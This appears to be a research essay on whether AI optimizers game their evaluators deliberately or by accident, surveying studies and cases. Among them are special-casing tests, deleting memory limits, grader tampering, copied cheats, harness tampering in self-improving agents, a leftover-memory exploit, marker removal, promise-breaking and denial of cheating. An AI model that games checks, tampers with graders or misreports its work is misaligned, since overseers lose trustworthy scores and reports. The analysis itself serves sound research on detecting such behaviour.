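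This drop is partly built into the experiment, because an agent that can't see an altered test has almost no way to know which wrong answer it requires. The agents also did worse on the original, unaltered tasks when they couldn't see the tests. An investigator should therefore give the agent a complete written description of the task whether or not it can see the tests. Otherwise, hiding the tests will also make the task harder to solve honestly.

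*Gaming Without an Attacker* comes closest to testing this inside an optimizer. Víctor Gallego had three models improve GPU programs in a simple loop that replaced the current program whenever a new one scored higher. Each program had to work for a range of settings, but the loop measured only some of them. Gallego then tested the winning programs on a setting held back from the search. Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 did not gain that much on the held-back one.

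Three of the task descriptions named the held-back setting by mistake, and some models wrote a special branch for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure and changed nothing else. All four of these branches disappeared when the model could not see the setting. In one case, speed on the held-back setting fell from 2.31 times the starting program's speed to 0.68 times.

So the information caused these branches. Selection could not have caused them, because the loop never measured the held-back setting. It is less clear that the models were gaming anything, since the setting was part of the task description, and programmers who are told that a program must handle two sizes often write a branch for each.

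Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces the gaming and that intent isn't needed. I don't think the experiment supports "alone", because every run included a language model. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for the measured setting of one task, it called this "the benchmark case" in its response, so it evidently had some notion of the evaluation. A case from another task looks much more like blind discovery. The same model sped up a shared routine in a way that made an unmeasured mode three times slower, and it never mentioned that mode in ten rounds of reasoning.

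Hiding the evaluator may also stop exploits from working without stopping the model from trying them. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents could not see how their work would be graded, but 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) still contained an attempt to raise the score without doing the work. Attempts to tamper with the grader never succeeded, because the grading used its own clean copy of the code. One model tried to guess the private random seeds by brute force. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any reward, so the results should include failed attempts as well as successful ones.

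### Restricting the edits

Some optimizers let the model rewrite a whole file, while others accept only small edits within marked blocks. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three optimizers on computer systems research problems and found that whole-file rewrites made gaming more frequent and more subtle.

One example comes from Prism, a task that assigns AI models to GPUs. A rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. In Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a path, but a whole-file rewrite left some of the data out of the broadcast and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

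This could be explained by a model taking advantage of its freedom or by a careless one. A careless model would do more damage with larger edits because rewriting a whole file gives it many more lines to forget. The Prism exploit needs only one lost variable and the common habit of writing code that catches errors and continues. The search then keeps the result because it scores well. A model that had spotted the weakness of the memory limit could have written the same program.

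Limiting the optimizer to small edits also makes some exploits impossible. If the memory limit is outside the editable block, neither an accidental nor a deliberate edit can remove it. That is a good reason to restrict edits, and Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small ones. But when a restriction prevents both accidental and deliberate exploits, we can't tell from a fall in exploits which kind was occurring before.

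The format may change what kind of edits the model makes. On one ALE-Bench problem, Pelleriti and colleagues classified 20% of the changed lines as repeated adjustments to constants when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote small edits, but only 2% when it rewrote whole programs. Comparing the two formats therefore means comparing different styles of programming as well as different amounts of freedom.

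An agent's behavior after a restriction can be more informative. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them. It did not stop agents from writing special cases for particular tests or redefining what "equal" means. If an agent had always edited the tests and began writing special cases only when it no longer could, that would suggest targeting, because a careless habit would not explain the switch to another method that achieves the same result.

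An investigator could also look at which protected lines the model changes. Suppose a file has 20 protected lines, and deleting any of four would raise the score. The optimizer lets the model rewrite the file, records every change to a protected line, and then restores those lines before scoring. If the model changes protected lines only by accident, about 20% of those changes should fall on the four that affect the score, provided that they are no more likely than the others to be changed by accident. If 60% fall on them, the model is probably using information about how they affect the score. Selection would not produce this pattern, because the search cannot reward changes that are undone before scoring.

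### Changing what the model believes

The experiments so far change what a model can see or do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what the model believes about its grader, then measures whether it behaves differently.

Their method trains two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one version, the documents claim that the grader prefers one coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The other version swaps the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt. The measure is

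*R*(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − *R*(grader prefers B, users prefer A),

where *R* is the share of programs written in style A. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users. The researchers usually convert the two rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that rates close to 0% or 100% don't hide a large effect.

The second preference rules out an innocent explanation by setting the users against the grader, so that the model has to choose between them. If a model learns only that graders like double quotes, it may assume that users like them too and switch to please the users. In early tests that changed only one preference, the researchers could not identify what a model was trying to satisfy.

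They also had reasons to use training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. Some of the claims are so odd that a model would probably disbelieve them in a prompt, and a capable model may recognize the statement as a test. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the trained copy might just imitate the example.

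To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The test identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that led them to cheat by editing unit tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose with that training from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

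The most striking results came from versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. After exposure to documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap grew from 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

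This kind of sensitivity is much stronger evidence of targeting than readable code, which a language model writes whether or not it is thinking about a grader. The two copies here started with the same skills and habits, do the same tasks, and differ in what they learned about the parties' preferences. If one breaks its promise far more often, the claims about those preferences must have influenced what it did. The result also doesn't depend on the model describing its reasons honestly.

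The argument still has gaps. Training on documents may change a model in unintended ways, and the documents about one party may be more persuasive than those about another. A result of zero is hard to interpret because models sometimes fail to recall the documents during a complicated task. Most of the tests used short programming tasks, which are quite unlike a search with hundreds of rounds.

For an AI-driven optimizer, the main limitation is that the method measures a tendency of the model, not the cause of a particular exploit. A model that is very sensitive to graders can still omit a line by accident. The inner model is also instructed to raise a score, so sensitivity to the grader is partly what its task requires.

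An investigator could adapt the method to the transaction scheduler's exploit by teaching one copy of the model that the evaluator accepts incomplete schedules while users need complete ones, and teaching the other that the evaluator needs complete schedules while users accept incomplete ones. Both copies would then write first drafts with no search and without seeing the real evaluator. If the first copy leaves out transactions much more often, its beliefs about the evaluator are producing the exploit, since carelessness would affect both copies equally.

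Changing the instructions is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. In one part of *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks when asked to follow the written task and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when told to stop and report any faulty test. New instructions would hardly reduce ordinary mistakes that much, so GPT-5 must have been able to notice the conflict between the written task and the tests. But the stricter prompt also gave it an acceptable way to finish without passing, so we can't attribute the change to its beliefs about the grader.

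### Crossing the model with the evaluator's code

None of these studies varies both the model and its access to the evaluator's code in the same search. A suitable experiment would have four arms, one for each combination of what writes the edits (a language model or a random mutator) and whether the evaluator's code is visible or hidden. Each arm would get the same number of evaluations, because every evaluated candidate is another opportunity to find the flaw by accident. The arms couldn't be matched on tokens instead, because a random mutator uses none.

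A language model's mutations can be replaced with random ones in practice. In *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which evolves mathematical formulas to fit data, researchers replaced the language model with an operator that swaps a random part of a formula for a randomly generated one. The search still ran, but accuracy fell. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) makes a similar comparison on programs in a small, restricted language. The small language matters because random edits to ordinary Python would mostly produce programs that don't run.

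A random mutator can't read the evaluator's code, but it can copy from it. In the visible condition, it should be able to insert fragments of that code into candidates. Otherwise, the language model could win just because it had useful names and numbers to paste. The possible explanations then predict different patterns of exploits:

| Explanation | Language model, code visible | Language model, code hidden | Random mutator, code visible | Random mutator, code hidden |
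|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple accident | Common | Common | Common | Common |
| Accident that needs fluent code | Common | Common | Rare | Rare |
| Lucky copying from the evaluator | Common | Rare | Common | Rare |
| Targeting based on the evaluator's code | Common | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Targeting based on a guess | Common | Common | Rare | Rare |

The evaluator would contain at least two deliberate flaws. Leaving out one step should be enough to trigger the first, as with the missing transactions. Triggering the second should require a specific value or name from the evaluator's code. The task also needs a known limit on honest scores, so that any higher score must come from an exploit. A separate, complete evaluator would check every candidate but play no part in the search. Both language-model arms should get the same task description and feedback.

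The main outcome would be the share of runs in which an exploit appears within 200 evaluations. The unit of analysis should be the whole run because candidates within a run share ancestors and so are not independent. The researchers should also record how many evaluations pass before the first exploit, how often an edit to a clean parent introduces one, how often the final winner contains one, and how many attempts fail.

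Suppose exploits appear in 30% of runs when the language model can see the code, and in 10% of runs in each of the other arms. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two language-model arms, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 62 runs in each. Testing whether visible code increases exploits more for the language model than for the random mutator would require about 95 runs in each arm. A reasonable plan is therefore 100 runs per arm, for a total of 400 runs and 80,000 evaluations. At the average token use in the experiments of Oved and colleagues, the 200 language-model runs would use just under a billion tokens.

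This works only if the flaws are fairly easy to exploit. If exploits appeared in only 1.3% of runs, the rate of attempts in *OWE-Bench*, detecting a doubling of that rate would take nearly 1,800 runs per arm.

Even with enough runs, the four arms could not distinguish an accident that needs fluent code from an exploit based on a good guess, since both are common with a language model and rare with random edits. A fifth arm could help, in which the language model saw the code of a false evaluator with a different flaw while the real evaluator still did the scoring. If the model wrote exploits for the flaw in the false code, and rarely did so when it saw no code, neither luck nor selection would explain it, because those exploits would earn nothing.

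## When search and model act together

An experiment that tests each model with each version of the evaluator's code treats the search and the model as separate factors. In an ordinary run, they influence each other, because the search keeps an exploit that the model wrote and then shows it to the model again. An investigator has to trace the exploit through that cycle before dividing responsibility between them.

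### How an exploit spreads through a run

1. The model writes an exploit, perhaps only once in a thousand edits.
2. The evaluator gives it a high score, and the search stores it in the archive.
3. The search puts it into later prompts, as the parent to edit or as an example of good work.
4. The model copies or refines it, and the new versions enter the archive with high scores of their own.

The third step is normal in these systems. The optimizer in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* shows the model the whole parent program and three to five others from the archive, chosen for high scores or variety. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), another evolutionary optimizer, builds its prompts from the top-scoring programs and some random ones. An exploit that outscores every legitimate program will therefore keep appearing in prompts until something beats it, unless a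 filter keeps it out. In the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

The fourth step depends on the model's skill. *EvoMaestro* (2026) contrasts the random mutations of older evolutionary systems with a language model's edits, which it calls "deliberate and semantically meaningful". But a model can deliberately improve a program without having identified why the program scores well. If a scheduler accidentally skips most of its transactions, a model editing it for speed may remove a few more steps and produce a stronger exploit.

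Copies of an exploit are weak evidence of intent because the prompt has already presented the exploit as a success. A later edit is more informative if it strengthens the exploit using a fact about the evaluator that was not in the parent program.

### Dividing the responsibility: an invented example

Suppose an inner model writes a certain exploit in 0.1% of its edits when the evaluator's code is hidden, and in 2% when the code is visible. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the draws are independent and that the search always keeps the exploit once it appears. The chance of finding it in *n* draws is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*, as before:

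| | One draw | 200 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Code hidden | 0.1% | 18.1% |
| Code visible | 2.0% | 98.2% |

Search and visible code together raise the chance by 98.1 percentage points. The search accounts for 18.0 of those points if we add it first, but 96.2 if we add it after making the code visible. Visible code accounts for the remaining 80.1 or 1.9 points. Two investigators could therefore run the same four conditions and blame different parts of the system because they added the two factors in a different order.

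One way to settle this is to average over both orders, which attributes about 57 points to the search and 41 to visibility. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the two factors evenly, and their shares add up to the whole increase, but it leaves out several things an investigator would want to know.

The split depends on the length of the run, even though the model behaves the same way in every run. With 20 draws, each factor gets about 17 points. With 2,000 draws, the search gets 92 points and visibility gets 8, because a search that long would probably have found the exploit without visible code. Visible code makes each draw 20 times as likely to contain the exploit, however many draws there are, so the ratio between the two rates is more stable than the split.

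An engineer also can't use the average to decide what to repair. Hiding the code would reduce the chance of gaming from 98% to 18%, and replacing the search with a single draw would reduce it to 2%. These reductions add up to 176 percentage points, far more than the original 98, because either change removes much of the same risk.

The average is also no evidence of intent, because a model that can see the code may understand the flaw or may only be copying a convenient name.

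The example covers only the first two steps of the cycle. Showing the exploit to the model again barely affects the chance that a first exploit appears, but it can greatly increase the number of later ones. Estimates of *p* should therefore count only first appearances.

### Which loopholes the optimizer finds first

If the first two steps work as described, the first exploit to spread should be one that the model produces fairly often and the evaluator accepts fairly often. Lyu and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small model against a judge. Exposure, the product of those two rates, correctly identified the first exploit to spread in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The reply that the model produced most often at the start spread first in only two of those runs.

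In those runs, the 14 kinds of empty reply made up about a quarter of the model's initial training examples. The researchers also ran a less artificial version with only two kinds, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the model produced one reply more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted which reply would take hold first in all six of these runs, and roughly when.

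Exposure was less useful for predicting what happened later. In three of the six runs, the other reply eventually replaced the first one. The judge accepted the replacement more often, which mattered more once the first exploit had become common. If the same thing happens in an archive, the exploit in the final program may not be the one that started the gaming, and an investigator who examines only that program could miss the first exploit.

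All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. The training method compared each reply with seven others to the same problem, so when few honest answers passed, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as it would have on easy problems. An evolutionary search should show a similar effect, because an exploit has less competition when honest candidates score badly.

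The study used only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the special preparation, the model produced the replies only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and none took hold. Even in the main runs, exploits had to be rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took hold, whereas an archive can preserve an exploit after a single success. An evolutionary search may therefore spread exploits that are too rare for this kind of training to reinforce.

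### Copying a teammate's cheat

The best evidence on whether models copy exploits comes from teams of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one visible test required a wrong answer. The instructions told them not to treat test inputs specially and to report any task they could not complete. Many agents also saw a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected", much like an archive with scores.

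In teams that built up their own record, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this difference could arise because agents are more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating is easy. Other experiments avoid this by giving agents a planted record. Adding one accepted cheat to that record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

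The cheat's label also affected how often agents copied it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The code was the same, so the agents were responding partly to the record's information about the evaluator. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read this. An AI-driven optimizer's prompts contain much the same information whenever they show a program with its score.

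But agents also learned the method from cheats that had failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. An optimizer that gives an exploit a low score but still shows it to the model could spread the exploit the same way.

An archive usually contains the inner model's own earlier work rather than a teammate's. In Vaid's test of this case, 72 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's.

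Cheating carried over to new tasks less reliably. Agents solved one problem while seeing either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then solved a second problem with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that worked on the second problem cheated. Most of the tendency seems to have stayed in the first agent's conversation and not passed through its notes. An optimizer that makes a fresh model call for each edit would therefore pass exploits on mainly through the archive.

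Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so models don't always copy the cheats they see. The experiments had no outer search. Honest code could never pass every test in them, whereas in most optimizers honest improvements compete with exploits.

### When honest work crowds out an exploit

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) worked out when copying wins that competition. They trained small models until the models cheated on coding tests, then gave the programs those models wrote to other models as references for new tasks. A stricter evaluator checked which of the new programs really worked.

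Suppose a small share *x* of the programs that pass the tests are exploits, and each new attempt sees *k* passing programs chosen at random. About *kx* of the attempts will see one exploit. If a fraction θ of those attempts copy it successfully, exploits make up about *kxθ* of all attempts, while honest programs pass at some rate *u*. Among the programs that pass, the share of exploits in the next round is therefore about *Rx*, where

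*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Exploits spread if *R* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. In an invented example with five references and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.6 on easy tasks, where 80% of honest attempts pass, and 2.5 on hard tasks, where only 20% do. The same model, with the same tendency to copy, could therefore fill an archive with exploits on the hard tasks but not on the easy ones.

The experiments fit this pattern. Hu and colleagues passed programs along chains of models, and each model learned from the one before. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. But on tasks that a model normally solved no more than half the time, exploits often persisted after the original cheating model had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one exploit became more common. It ended the test run early and reported success before any failure could be recorded.

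As that exploit passed along the chain, the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. This could happen even if no model meant to persuade anyone, because an exploit that looks legitimate is more likely to be copied.

Models differed greatly in how often they copied. Given ten programs with a configuration file that made failed tests appear to pass, Claude Opus 4.7 produced exploits 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, a newer Claude model never copied but the OpenAI models did, so neither study supports a general ranking of companies. But on tasks where GPT-5.5's first attempt failed, it produced an exploit 14.5% to 24.9% of the time after seeing the error messages.

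The formula assumes that references come at random from all passing programs. An archive that favors high scores selects a successful exploit as a reference far more often than random sampling would. Exploits can therefore spread in an evolutionary search even when *R* is below 1.

### Exploits in the ancestry of the best agent

Some optimizers improve their own agents over many rounds, so early exploits can persist for a long time. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such exploits in the published runs of several systems. ADAS has a model write new agent designs, and AFlow searches for better workflows. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and HyperAgents, coding agents rewrite their own code.

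The auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the changes from each iteration and flagged any that compromised how the system ran, scored, selected or recorded its agents. One example is an edit that replaces the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Cannot be reconstructed |
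| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

To measure the auditor's accuracy, the researchers planted pairs of edits in real changes. Both edits in a pair seemed to do the same job, but only one was tampering. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

The second error rate is per edit, but the table counts whole iterations, which may contain many edits. If an iteration contained three harmless edits of the kind used in the test, Luna would wrongly flag at least one about 18% of the time. False alarms could therefore explain AFlow's entire rate. For them to explain the ADAS rate, each iteration would need about 29 such edits, which seems much less likely. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real cases too.

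In DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. This fits the amplification loop, but it doesn't prove that selection favored the tampering. The search keeps or rejects a whole agent, so a harmful edit can survive because it came with a useful one. The number of findings in an ancestry also grows with the number of ancestors, even if tampering has no effect on the score. A better test would compare how often tampering occurs in the winner's ancestors and in the rejected agents. An investigator could also undo a flagged edit and see whether the score falls.

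The audit's definition of tampering does not depend on the model's intent or on whether the edit raised the score, so the findings include accidents, and some may not be exploits.

### A run in which gaming fell

In the cases so far, the search kept exploits that the model produced. A search that rewrites the agent itself can also change how often the agent produces exploits, and in one case the agent produced them less often.

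Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system from Weco AI called AIDE². An outer agent running Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly rewrote the code of a research agent that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The researchers then measured gaming on GPU programs, a type of task that had played no part in the selection. They tested 38 combinations of a GPU program and a model-training task:

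| Agent | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Agent developed by human engineers | 39% |

They counted a program as gaming if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of that speedup during real training. As in Weco's earlier study, this definition can include legitimate programs whose gains don't carry over. The gaming rate would also fall if the later agents produced fewer programs that looked fast in isolation.

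The drop from 55% to 32% is nine cases out of 38, in a single line of agents. Some of the cases may share a GPU program, so they may not be fully independent. I think this is reasonable evidence that selection does not always increase gaming, but it is too little to estimate how often selection reduces it.

AIDE²'s selection method may have helped. Each research agent saw public scores while it worked, but the system accepted a rewritten agent only if its solutions did better on private data. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewritten agents that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. A search that relied on public scores might have kept some of these agents.

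The rewrites themselves could explain the drop in other ways. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that private data would determine the score and that robust solutions were preferable. They also replaced the full history of earlier programs with a short summary of the original program and recent attempts. If models pick up exploits from their history, a shorter history would weaken the third step of the cycle. The rewrites also added a rule meant to avoid choosing programs with lucky scores. That rule cannot explain the drop, at least on the benchmarks where the researchers replayed it, because it never changed which program the agent chose.

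The outer agent also found a scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one failed, and patched it. An auditor that flagged every change to the scoring process would have counted this repair as tampering.

Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites reduced the gaming. To test the two main candidates, they could restore the full history in one copy of the final agent, remove the reminder about private data from another copy, and measure both on the same 38 combinations.

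## Reaching a verdict in real cases

An investigator can rarely run all these tests after an incident. Usually only a few clues survive, and they may conflict. Once held-out tasks have ruled out overfitting, the investigator can combine the clues using Bayes' rule. The investigator starts with the odds that the exploit was targeted rather than found blindly, then multiplies them by how many times as likely each clue is under targeted exploitation as under blind discovery.

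### How often current models game evaluators

The starting odds depend partly on how readily models cheat when they can. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added an "admin" folder to each of 89 command-line tasks. The folder held the reference solution and the tests, and software logged any access to them. Five models attempted every task under five versions of the instructions.

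Without a warning, the models opened these files in 22.7% (Kimi K3) to 47.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. With a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, the rate fell to between 11.8% and 25.0% for four of the models but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. Agents also opened the files more often on harder tasks.

The log misses any cheating that doesn't involve the folder, so the true rates could be higher. But opening the folder isn't always gaming. The note inside described the contents without telling agents not to use them, and in one final report Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The rates with a warning are therefore a better guide to deliberate gaming.

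The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, covers newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) because there are only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan also counts misconduct that has little to do with a scorer, such as deleting another team's file to free up disk space.

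The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show:

| Test | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|
| EvilGenie, a coding test | At most 2% |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 14.1% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, with a general warning | 17.4% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | 30.7% |
| ImpossibleBench, where honest work cannot pass | At least 78% |

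The thoroughness of the audit matters too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of passes on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, though the audits covered different sets of models.

A low cheating rate may also mean that the model recognized the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 a task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work. An inner model has no particular reason to think that anyone is studying its honesty, so the rate without that information may be more relevant.

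A reasonable guess is that a recent model from OpenAI or Anthropic cheats in between 1% and 20% of the cases where it notices an opportunity to. For some other companies' models, the figure could exceed 50%.

### From a gaming rate to starting odds

The investigator can't use these rates directly as a prior, because they measure how often a model cheats. In an investigation, the exploit already exists and the question is how it arose. Suppose that a fraction *t* of the model's edits introduce a targeted exploit and a fraction *a* introduce an accidental one. If these rates stay constant, the first exploit to appear is targeted with probability

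*t*/(*t* + *a*).

A longer run makes an exploit more likely, as in the earlier two-factor example, but doesn't change this fraction. A careless evaluator raises *a*, because more slips will earn a high score, which weakens the case against the model.

In the tests above, the opportunity was mostly in plain sight, but an inner model has to notice the flaw first. As an invented example, suppose it notices the flaw in 2% of edits and 0.1% of edits exploit it by accident. If the model takes 5% of the opportunities it notices, *t* is also 0.1%, and the prior probability of targeting is 50%. The prior falls to 17% if the model takes 1% of them and rises to 91% if it takes half.

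### Weighing the clues

Suppose the prior probability that the exploit was targeted is 50%, and the investigator finds three pieces of text that mention the check it evades: the model's reasoning, a comment in the code, and a summary the model wrote afterward. Taken alone, each is three times as likely if the exploit was targeted. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of 27 to 1, or 96%.

That is far too confident, because all three come from the same model in the same session. A model that mentions a check in its reasoning will probably mention it again in a comment, whether or not it was aiming at a flaw. The investigator should ask how much each clue adds to those already counted. All the values in this table are illustrative:

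| Clue | Probability if targeted | Probability if accidental | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the check | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Comment mentions it too, given the reasoning | 80% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Summary mentions it too, given both | 90% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Exploit disappears from replays with the evaluator's code hidden | 64% | 8% | 8.0 |

The three texts together now give odds of only 3.6 to 1, or 78%. The replay is a separate experiment, so the odds can be multiplied by its full ratio, which raises them to 29 to 1, or 97%. Treating all four clues as independent would have given 99.5%, leaving about a seventh as much doubt as the evidence justifies. The prior also matters, because the same evidence leads to 85% if the investigator starts from 17%.

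Similarly, copies of an exploit that all descend from one edit are evidence of only one event.

A model's denial is weak evidence that an exploit was accidental. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. If a model denies 70% of its targeted exploits and 95% of its accidental ones (again invented figures), a denial lowers the probability that an exploit was targeted only from 50% to 42%.

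It helps to decide in advance how much certainty a verdict needs. One workable rule is to call a case undetermined if the estimated probability of targeting is between one-third and two-thirds. A case is also undetermined if nobody kept the evidence needed to tell the explanations apart, because the estimate is then the prior, which describes models in general rather than this incident. Under the one-third to two-thirds rule, the KV-cache programs that left out a step were probably blind discoveries, and the CloudCast programs that searched for their evaluator were probably targeted.

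### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, small programs for graphics chips. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users soon tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

Sakana then acknowledged that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the statement. Outside programmers traced the exploit to leftover memory, which can fool an evaluator like this:

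1. An earlier calculation, such as the reference program's, writes the correct answer to a block of the chip's memory.
2. The software releases the block for reuse without erasing it.
3. The candidate kernel asks for space for its own answer and receives the same block.
4. The kernel writes little or nothing there, and the evaluator finds the old answer and accepts it.

The kernel looks correct, and also very fast because it has skipped most of the work.

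This could easily have arisen by accident. Programmers often reserve memory for an answer without clearing it, because they expect the program to overwrite it. If a bug leaves the answer unwritten, the program returns whatever was in that memory before. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed the false speedup on a subtle mistake in the code. Wafer, a company that uses language models to write kernels, had a related problem in a different system. It began clearing cached memory between timing runs so that old data would be less likely to hide a faulty kernel.

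Public descriptions made the episode sound deliberate. The newsletter Import AI (2025) wrote that the system "essentially marked its own homework". A kernel that fails to write its answer would fit that description even if the failure was unplanned.

Sakana's statement leaves open whether the model could read the evaluation code, which makes a large difference. Models of the period varied widely in how readily they cheated. In a chess test described in *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, o1-preview hacked the game in 16% of ordinary runs and o3 in 72%. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did so only when told to win at all costs.

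For a rough estimate, suppose 1% of edits accidentally leave the answer unwritten and the model notices the evaluator's flaw in 2% of edits. If the model exploits the flaw 16% of the time when it notices it, the prior probability that it targeted the flaw is 24%. If it does so 72% of the time, the prior is 59%. But the exploit looked like an ordinary bug. If only a third of targeted exploits would look like one, the probability of targeting falls to between 10% and 32%. If the model could read the evaluation code, it might have noticed the flaw in 10% of edits, which would raise the range to 35% to 71%.

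The best verdict is blind discovery, with about 70% confidence after allowing for the possibility that the model could see the evaluation code. The full prompt for the edit that first left the answer unwritten is the record most likely to change this verdict. If that prompt contained the evaluation code, the verdict would be undetermined. Kernels that had the same bug but failed the check, because the memory happened to hold something else, would strengthen the case for an accident.

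### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025, Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia presented the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), one of the self-rewriting systems in the tampering audit. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an attempt to have the system fix this itself.

The researchers wrote a function that scored agents on false claims of tool use, which it detected using markers the researchers had added. They asked the DGM to improve this score and told it not to remove the markers. Many of its solutions reduced the false claims, but in some cases the DGM removed the markers. One of those solutions earned a perfect score because the function could no longer detect false claims.

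Sakana's account does not specify which parts of the scoring function, if any, the researchers hid from the agent. Hiding the function would have offered limited protection anyway, because the agent could tell from its instruction that the markers mattered. The DGM's agent therefore had a strong hint about where to look, whereas the model that wrote the kernels would have had to discover a flaw in its evaluator.

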